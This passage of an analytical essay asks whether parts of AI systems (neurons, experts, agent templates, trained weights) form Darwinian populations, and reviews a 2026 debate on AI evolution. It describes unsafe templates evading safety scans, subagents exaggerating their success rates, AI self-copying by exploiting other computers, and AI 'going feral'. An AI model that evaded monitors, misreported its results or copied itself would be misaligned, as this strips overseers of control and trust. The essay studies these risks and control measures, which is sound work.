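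Shah and Khan tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with 768 removable neurons. Before pruning, the network recognized 98.1% of the test digits. Removing the 35% of neurons with the lowest masses reduced accuracy to about 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%. These figures come from a single training run for each rule, without a comparison to removing neurons at random, so it is hard to tell how well the masses identify useless neurons.

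No neuron went extinct during training, though Shah and Khan present pruning as extinction. Every mass stayed above 0.6, and more than half ended between 0.6 and 0.7. Neurons disappeared only because Shah and Khan removed them afterward, using a cutoff chosen to reach each pruning target.

The settings probably made extinction impossible. Training took about 9,400 steps, and Shah and Khan limited the strength of selection in each one. If their limit applies to the whole growth term, a neuron's mass could shrink by at most 0.005% per step, so even a neuron that lost the maximum at every step would end with a mass near 0.63. To reach 0.01 at that rate, it would need almost 200 passes through the training data instead of 20. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether selection would remove neurons in a longer run.

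Even with more time, a neuron's mass would be more like a volume control than a count of individuals. A neuron with a mass of 2 has a stronger output but is still one neuron. Shah and Khan also tested a rule with "mutation", but it only pulls each mass toward a fixed value and doesn't create new kinds of neurons. All the new variation comes from gradient descent changing the weights.

### Arthur's case for gradient descent

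Arthur avoids the problem of finding individuals by applying cumulative selection to the network as a whole. The weights are its features, and their current values are its state. Each training step uses a random sample of the data, which makes the weights vary. When the network performs badly, the gradient is usually large and the weights change quickly. Near an optimum they change slowly, so good states last longer. Each state resembles the one before because the steps are small. Arthur concludes that gradient descent meets all three of his conditions.

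Arthur acknowledges the objection that the gradient directs variation toward improvement, but he sees little harm in including biased searches. He compares them to selective breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions even though people control it.

Breeding is an imperfect comparison because a breeder chooses among animals that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates a change and makes it without trying alternatives. A program that changes the weights at random and keeps only the changes that help would be a closer match to Arthur's combination lock. In a network with a million weights, a helpful random step reduces the loss, on average, by less than a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. Nearly all of the progress in gradient descent therefore comes from the direction of the changes rather than from good states lasting longer.

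A state can also last for reasons unrelated to performance. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative. If a neuron's input is negative for every training example, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops changing its incoming weights. These weights are very persistent by Arthur's measure, but the neuron contributes nothing. Arthur's definition can still include gradient descent if it allows directed variation, but it then covers both gradient descent and selection on undirected variation, which find improvements in very different ways.

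### Experts that learn more the more they are used

Some networks have parts that are easier to treat as individuals. In a mixture-of-experts network, a design common in large language models, some layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token and learn from it.

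An expert that starts slightly better can receive more tokens, get more training, improve faster and then receive even more tokens. Others may get so little training that they never become useful. Since this wastes most of the network, developers usually add a penalty or an adjustment that spreads the tokens more evenly.

The experts vary, and some are used more than others. But heavier use doesn't create more copies of an expert, so one that handles 30% of the tokens is still one expert, just as Alice was one character when she gave every answer. Load balancing also counteracts differences in use, which would matter if use led to copying.

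Some developers, however, create their experts by duplicating one block of an already trained network several times. Each expert inherits the block's weights and passes the parenthood test, because a change to the original block before copying would appear in every expert. This produces only one generation, as with subagents launched from a fixed template. All the offspring also have the same parent, so no parent has outcompeted another.

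A developer could turn the experts into a Darwinian population by repeating the copying. Suppose every month a program deletes the least-used of 64 experts and replaces it with a slightly altered copy of the most-used one. Experts would vary, the most-used ones would leave more offspring, and the offspring would inherit their parents' weights. The alteration matters because identical experts that receive the same tokens also receive the same training and stay identical. How often an expert is used would also have to depend on something its copy inherits. If the router sent many tokens to an expert only because of a quirk in the router's scores, and the program didn't copy those scores, the copy might receive hardly any tokens.

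### Replacing units that do little

Networks trained for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose their ability to learn, partly because many of their units (individual neurons) become inactive or nearly useless. Some continual-learning methods therefore reset these units during training.

A method called continual backpropagation keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. It periodically resets a few of the lowest-scoring units. Each one gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't immediately disturb the network. The method also exempts new units from resets for a while, because their low scores would otherwise cause them to be reset again.

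This method removes units based on their performance and steadily adds new ones, but the new units have no parents in the network, so in population terms they are immigrants. Their incoming weights come from the same kind of random draw as the original units' weights, regardless of which existing units perform well.

Bourrat's simulations suggest why inheritance matters, since the longest-lived type took over only once offspring inherited their parent's chance of survival. Reset units have an advantage over Bourrat's randomly drawn newborns because training improves each unit after it is reset. They may come to resemble successful units because both learn from the same data, but that resemblance comes from a common cause rather than inheritance, as it does between two subagents launched from one template.

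A program could add inheritance by copying a successful unit instead of giving a new unit random weights. It would give the copy the same incoming weights and split each outgoing weight equally between the two units, so that a weight of 0.8 became two of 0.4 and the network's output stayed the same. A small random change to one unit would then let the two learn different things.

Such a network would have births and inheritance, but copying the best unit may not be very useful. Two identical units do no more than one unit with larger outgoing weights, so a copy is useful only if it later changes. A random unit may be more likely to detect something the network has missed, so if the goal is to keep the network able to learn, there is good reason to replace its weakest units with random ones instead of copies of its strongest.

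### What continual learning adds to a frozen network

A frozen network's weights don't change as it performs tasks, so what one subagent learns can reach later ones only through files. The research system's weekly weight update adds another route. If the training data include the record of a patent subagent that read the claims first, next week's weights may make later subagents more likely to do the same, even if the company deletes every note about the habit.

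An engineer can open a routine in a skill library and delete one line, but there is usually no single place in the weights to remove a habit from. The habit may also spread to news subagents, which use the same weights but had no part in developing it. Later training can overwrite the habit.

Continual learning also lets variation build up. Suppose 1,000 subagents run each week. Half of them read the claims first and succeed on 60% of their tasks, while the others succeed on 40%. The company trains the model only on successful runs, and the updated model reproduces the proportions in its training data. The share that reads the claims first rises to 60% after one week, 69% after two and 77% after three, following the replicator dynamics. If a subagent happens to find a better method and succeeds, that method can enter the training data too. This resembles Charbonneau's spreadsheet with a new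 row for each new variant.

The individuals in this process are runs, and it is hard to assign them parents. Replacing one run among hundreds in the training data would change the new weights very slightly, and every run in the following week would share that change. A habit can therefore spread and accumulate improvements without clear lines of descent and without any part of the network multiplying.

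New variation can still be too scarce or of the wrong kind. In another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a model started with three built-in policies. The first, with an initial share of 80%, answered questions labeled 2024 and refused those from later years. The second (15%) answered questions up to 2025, and the third (5%) answered up to 2026. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's answers for that year but left it doing badly on 2026 and 2027. The second and third policies earn the same reward on 2025 questions, and the second started out three times as common, so this result is expected from how the ordinary gradient treats ties. Further training on 2026 questions improved the answers for 2026 but not for 2027, whose questions all three policies refused.

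This could happen without the model deliberately interfering with its own training, because the reward was the same for policies that differed only on later questions. A system that learns continually from this week's tasks could have the same problem with next week's tasks.

The company could create real lines of descent by training several sets of weights and copying the best. Each week it might train four candidates on different samples of the record, test them, and start the next four from copies of the best one. The candidates would differ, the best would leave four offspring and the others none, and the offspring would inherit nearly all of the best one's weights. The individuals would then be whole networks, and the neurons and experts inside them would still have no offspring.

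## How much follows when the conditions are met

Lewontin's conditions are met when a company trains four sets of weights each week and copies the best one, and also when a company's skill library fills up with date converters. Natural selection can occur in both cases, but a population that meets the conditions may barely change, or may change quickly for a few weeks and then stop. The change may also be bad for the system that contains the population.

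### Marginal and full Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree. Full or "paradigm" cases can evolve new and useful structures, such as eyes. Minimal cases meet the basic conditions but lack much of what makes selection powerful, and marginal cases meet them only roughly. In *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the 2009 book, O'Connor (2012) explains that Godfrey-Smith places each population in an imaginary space with an axis for each relevant feature. Godfrey-Smith lists five features and calls the list incomplete.

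In a 2011 exchange with Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described what goes wrong when inheritance is unfaithful, when small changes have large effects, or when success depends little on an individual's own traits. The table applies all five features to templates.

| Feature | What happens when it is low | What could lower it for templates |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful inheritance | Improvements disappear in copying faster than they build up | A model rewrites each copy in its own words |
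| Abundant variation | Selection soon runs out of alternatives | The company keeps only five templates |
| Competition over reproduction | Successful types spread without displacing poor ones | The system never retires a template |
| Small changes with small effects | The population gets stuck, because no series of small improvements leads to a better design | One wrong character stops a script from working |
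| Success that depends on the individual's own features | Types spread mostly by chance | The orchestrator gives some templates easier tasks |

Almost any change to Eurisko's early rules, however small, ruined them. O'Connor doubts that a single number can capture how large the effects of small changes are in a population. In one population, every small change might have a moderate effect, while in another, half the changes have no effect and the other half have drastic ones. The averages could be equal, but the populations would evolve differently. Templates are probably more like the second population, since most rewordings of an English instruction change very little, while a typo in a file path can stop a subagent from working at all. Godfrey-Smith concedes that rough grades such as "high" and "low" may be the best anyone can do.

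Even strong differences in reproduction don't improve a population if they don't depend on the individuals' own features. Suppose two patent templates are equally good. The orchestrator happens to send one English filings, where either template would succeed 80% of the time. It sends the other an equal number of scanned Japanese filings, where either would succeed 50% of the time. If the system copies templates according to their success, the one with the English filings takes over. It then handles the Japanese filings as well, and the overall success rate stays at 65%.

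The same feature is low for most cells in an animal's body. A liver cell and an egg cell carry the same genes, but only the egg can have descendants in the next generation, because of its position in the body. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of Darwinian character "de-Darwinizing". The single-celled ancestors of animals competed with one another much more freely, and cancer cells do so again. An orchestrator that launches every subagent from a fixed template has a similar effect, because a subagent can't gain offspring by doing well.

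### Selection among the parts of an organism

Lewontin described several populations that live inside other organisms. In the fungus Neurospora, a mutant called poky has defective mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food. When a cell contains both normal and defective mitochondria, the defective ones eventually take over even though they are worse for the fungus, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones.

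A mutant particle in another fungus, Aspergillus, also displaces its normal counterpart, but it never takes over the species because fungi with only the mutant form die. Selection among the particles favors the mutant, but selection among whole fungi favors the normal type.

Some chromosomes have a similar bias. Each member of a pair normally has an even chance of ending up in a sperm or egg, but a biased chromosome gets into more than half of them. In two species of fruit fly, females with two copies of such a chromosome reproduce less, which keeps it from taking over. In house mice, selection acts at three levels. Certain gene variants get into more than their share of successful sperm, but mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population can go extinct if a variant that causes sterility takes over.

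Tumors also result from selection among cells. During healing, some cells divide faster than usual, then slow down once the repair is complete. Tumor cells lack this control, so they keep dividing and crowd out normal cells. Radiation and chemotherapy reduce the fitness of tumor cells by killing dividing cells.

Selection among parts can help the whole, however. Lewontin cites the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet's theory that the body has thousands of types of immune cell, each making a different antibody. When a foreign substance enters the body, the cells whose antibody fits it multiply. Unlike in the case of the defective mitochondria, the property that gives an immune cell more descendants is also the one the body needs.

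Opposed selection may be overrepresented among the cases biologists observe. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other. Lewontin calculated that, without opposition, the inferior version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. Biologists will rarely observe such a short contest unless something keeps the losing version in the population. Similarly, if a harmful template spreads without opposition, an auditor who inspects the system later may find only a uniform collection of templates, with no sign that there was ever a better alternative.

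### One system with no rivals

Selection among whole fungi works because there are many of them. When one dies of its mutant particles, the descendants of others can take its place. If the templates in a lone AI system ruin it, they may disappear with it, but no healthier system exists to replace it.

Suppose a company runs two equally large installations of the research system, A and B. One template includes requests for so many launches that it leaves twice as many copies a week as any other, while making the answers worse. It starts as 20% of the templates in A and 80% in B. After a week, its share has risen to 33% in A and 89% in B, or from 50% to 61% overall. The company sees that A gives better answers, so it replaces the two installations with three copies of A and one of B. The template's overall share is now 47%, lower than at the start, even though its share rose within both installations.

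If the company ran only installation A, nothing would offset the template's gains. Its share would rise from 20% to 80% in four weeks and to 97% in seven.

Having several installations doesn't help for long if they are all alike. Once the company has discarded B, the greedy template spreads at the same rate in every remaining copy of A. Starting each new installation from one randomly chosen template would restore the differences between installations, because some would then contain only greedy templates and others none. This is why the bottleneck matters in collective reproduction. Animals that develop from a single cell begin with little variation among their own cells but can still differ a good deal from one another.

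A system without rivals needs another way to oppose harmful selection among its parts. The most direct is to make copying depend on what the whole system needs, as with the immune cells. An orchestrator could test the entire system with each new template and copy the template only if the final answers improve, though this depends on how well the test measures improvement.

Another option is to prevent parts from reproducing separately. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms, involved changes of this kind. These changes suppressed fitness differences among the parts and gave selection more opportunity to act on the whole. If an orchestrator always copied its full set of templates together, no template could increase its share of the set. This would also stop good templates from spreading, so the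 company would have to improve the set in some other way.

The company could also save the whole system regularly and restore an earlier version when performance falls. In the example, restoring the original version of A every two weeks would keep the greedy template from exceeding 50%. But each restoration would also erase everything useful the system had learned in those two weeks, unless someone separated it out first.

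Animals inherit their controls on cell division from ancestors that survived long enough to breed, whereas a new kind of AI system has only the controls its designers thought of or adopted from earlier systems.

Experiments with self-copying programs show what can happen when such controls are weak. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created, small programs compete for memory and processing time inside one computer. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter, faster-copying programs evolved first, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce. Programs that exploited the parasites evolved next, along with forms of immunity and cooperation.

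Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, began with a hand-designed program that copied other programs with occasional errors. Short parasitic programs appeared almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. In models of this kind, parasites lead to extinction unless compartments or spatial patterns prevent it. The copying programs also became shorter and evolved a way to slow copying down, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

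Templates don't usually copy one another, but an orchestrator that copies any template meeting a simple rule could be exploited in much the same way. A template that contributed little could still spread if other templates' work qualified it for copying.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The recent debate about natural selection in AI mostly concerns whole systems, which companies build, sell and replace. Some of its arguments also apply to the parts of a single system, but others depend on a market or on AI systems escaping human control.

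In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will favor selfish AI agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. Organizations that refuse to use the less constrained agent may lose to those that do.

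The argument about constraints can still apply inside a single system, even though there is no market there. Suppose one patent template forbids subagents to copy text from subscription databases, while a variant leaves out the rule and its subagents answer more questions. If the orchestrator copies templates according to how many questions their subagents answer and doesn't check for violations, the variant spreads. This doesn't require either template to have interests of its own.

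Hendrycks also expects AI generations to be very short, with several perhaps passing in minutes. The parts of a system could reproduce just as quickly, but an orchestrator that copies templates after only a few trials will often copy ones that succeeded by chance.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) disagree with Hendrycks about what follows from Lewontin's conditions, which they regard as minimal criteria. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less fully Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people can breed animals for docility, and even fierce competition between breeders doesn't have to produce aggressive animals. They do agree that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without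 human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026). Breeders set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, while selection in an ecosystem arises from an open environment and human control weakens. The three researchers think current research is moving AI toward the ecosystem scenario and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of that system's agents reproduce.

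A company can control reproduction inside an AI system without choosing the selection criterion. It might keep its skill library in a secure sandbox and be able to delete any file, without deciding what makes a routine multiply. If subagents save adapted versions of whatever they retrieve, date converters spread because they are needed often. Boudry counts the often unconscious choices of thousands of medieval farmers as breeding, but this case is more like a farmer replanting whatever seed spilled nearest the barn. The library's selection criterion has emerged from use, as in an ecosystem, although nothing has escaped the sandbox.

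Selection can also act at several stages with different criteria. Müller and colleagues point out that a developer may select AI systems for docility while online platforms later select them for holding users' attention. Boudry answers that platforms are still breeding AI for traits people want, which may be harmful but isn't blind evolution. A template may likewise pass a safety test, spread because of its broad description, and later survive a cull because users like its confident tone. The safety test doesn't determine which of the safe templates will dominate, and a test run only once won't catch unsafe variants that arise later.

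### Fast changes and imperfect control

The two sides also draw different conclusions from how AI systems change. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, so lineages become tangled and selection loses much of its influence. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a more worrying suggestion from Müller and colleagues that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that supplies them. They expect such planned changes, along with inheritance of acquired traits, to make AI evolution faster than biological evolution.

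Both points can be true because Boudry and Friederich ask how much of a change selection explains, while Müller and colleagues ask how quickly a dangerous trait could appear. A model that rewrites templates may account for most of the improvement and also produce a harmful variant that random edits would almost never reach. Change can therefore be fast even when selection is weak.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the researchers' view that any imperfect control over unwanted AI reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

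This applies to parts of an AI system. Suppose some of an orchestrator's templates tell subagents to skip safety checks. One in 100 of these unsafe templates uses wording that a weekly scan never detects, and each scan deletes 90% of the others. If the system copies all survivors equally often, the undetectable ones make up 9% of the unsafe templates after one scan, 50% after two and 91% after three. If each scan deleted only half of the detectable ones, the undetectable ones would make up about 7% after three.

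The stricter scan is still better at first because it leaves far fewer unsafe templates. But the survivors can multiply without further check from that scan. Unlike a doctor fighting an infection, a company can list every template and compare it with an approved copy. It can't do this for a habit that continual learning has spread through the weights.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI for intelligence is riskier than breeding cows for milk, because intelligence may affect whether people can stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed humans without becoming harder to control. The concern is narrower for a population of templates on fixed weights, because selecting templates doesn't make the underlying model more intelligent. Selection may still favor templates that give subagents more tools, permissions or freedom, if doing so raises the templates'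 scores.

Boudry is less worried than Müller and colleagues, even about feral AI. He expects a continuing arms race, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The digital experiments suggest that whether hosts survive depends partly on how the population is arranged. In the models that Hickinbotham and colleagues describe, compartments or spatial patterns prevented parasites from destroying the whole population. An AI system whose subagents all use one shared store may have neither.

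### Deception and the exchange of July 2026

In a letter to the journal that had published Müller and colleagues' article, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, without waiting for certainty. They pointed out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that this copying did not result from evolution, but it could allow evolution to begin.

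Self-copying would also give rivals to a system that previously had none, and selection among these whole systems could then oppose harmful selection among their parts. Selection among whole fungi holds the Aspergillus mutant in check because the mutant harms the fungus. Similarly, selection among self-copying AI systems would favor parts that helped those systems survive and multiply, but it would not necessarily favor systems that serve people.

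The reply also warns that deceptive AI could gain leverage over humans and use it to acquire more abilities, including replication. Boudry later answers in *What Does AI Want?* that today's language models only appear deceptive. In biology, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Genes have "interests" in this sense because their future numbers depend on the result, even though they have no intentions. Boudry sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, because its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

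A template inside the system could meet Boudry's criterion even if the whole model does not. Suppose subagents report their own success rates, and the orchestrator makes more copies of templates with high reported rates. A template whose instructions lead subagents to exaggerate is then copied more often, and its copies inherit those instructions. This process selects for deception even if no subagent intends to deceive.

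Meeting the conditions doesn't mean that a drive for self-preservation would soon follow. Boudry thinks such drives would require direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, and a system that copies its templates weekly has only 52 generations a year. But a simple exploit like the one used by Eurisko's H59 could spread within months if it doubled the number of copies a template leaves.

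Müller and colleagues also warn that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, so rare catastrophic failures may escape testing. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics, but this doesn't address rare failures. A template that causes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through a 1,000-task test without one. Unlike dog breeders, though, engineers can read and edit the inherited text, which should help when the cause of a failure is visible there.

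Later in July, Rana and Singh argued that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable thresholds. They want the results of their five-property check to affect whether a developer may release a system. Their proposed limits include a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own, shutdown tests that developers specify in advance, and signed agent variants that developers can revoke.

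Signed variants would be useful inside a single system too, because a company that discovered a harmful template could trace and disable its descendants. An auditor who found all five properties would still need to measure how faithfully parts inherit their traits, how many types compete, and how much their success depends on their own features to determine how strong selection is.

### Harris's model of self-designing programs

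Harris replaces the analogies with a mathematical model in which a program's fitness is the computing power that people give its descendants. Average fitness can fall, but it approaches the highest reachable value, f*, if fitness has an upper limit and the system uses η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of starting a line of locked copies.

To see why, let a be a threshold slightly below f*. Locked lines with fitness above a grow by a factor of more than a in each generation, while the rest of the population grows by a factor of at most a. This is immediate for programs with fitness a or less. An unlocked program with higher fitness sends at least a fraction η of its offspring into a locked line above the threshold, so it adds at most (1 − η)f* offspring to the rest of the population, which is below a if a is close enough to f*. The locked lines above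 the threshold must therefore eventually take over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to f*.

A fitter line can take a long time to overtake its rival. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 gains only 2.6% per generation on a rival with a fitness of 1.90. If it starts at one in a thousand, it takes about 266 generations to become as common as the rival, or just over five years of weekly copying.

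The result can fail if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its descendants, most of them useless, outnumber all the earlier locked lines, and this can happen repeatedly. In a single AI system, limited computing power normally sets an upper limit. Harris also considers a weaker requirement, that every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that long-run average growth stays above ηf*, which is a tenth of the maximum if η is 10%.

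High fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they want. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from capability and from deceiving its evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 10 units and deception at most 2, the population approaches a fitness of 12, with both at their maximum. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently, so a program never has to give up capability to deceive. If deception made programs much less capable, selection might remove it instead.

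Harris suggests basing programs' reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving human evaluators would not help them reproduce. Inside an AI system, the evaluator is often another language model, and parts that mislead it could spread just as programs that deceive people could.

The model leaves out communication between programs and the merging of their code, both of which are routine when subagents share a skill library. Saving locked, exact copies of successful templates, as recommended, protects good ones from careless rewriting, but if the scores are unreliable, it also preserves those that succeeded by misleading the evaluator.
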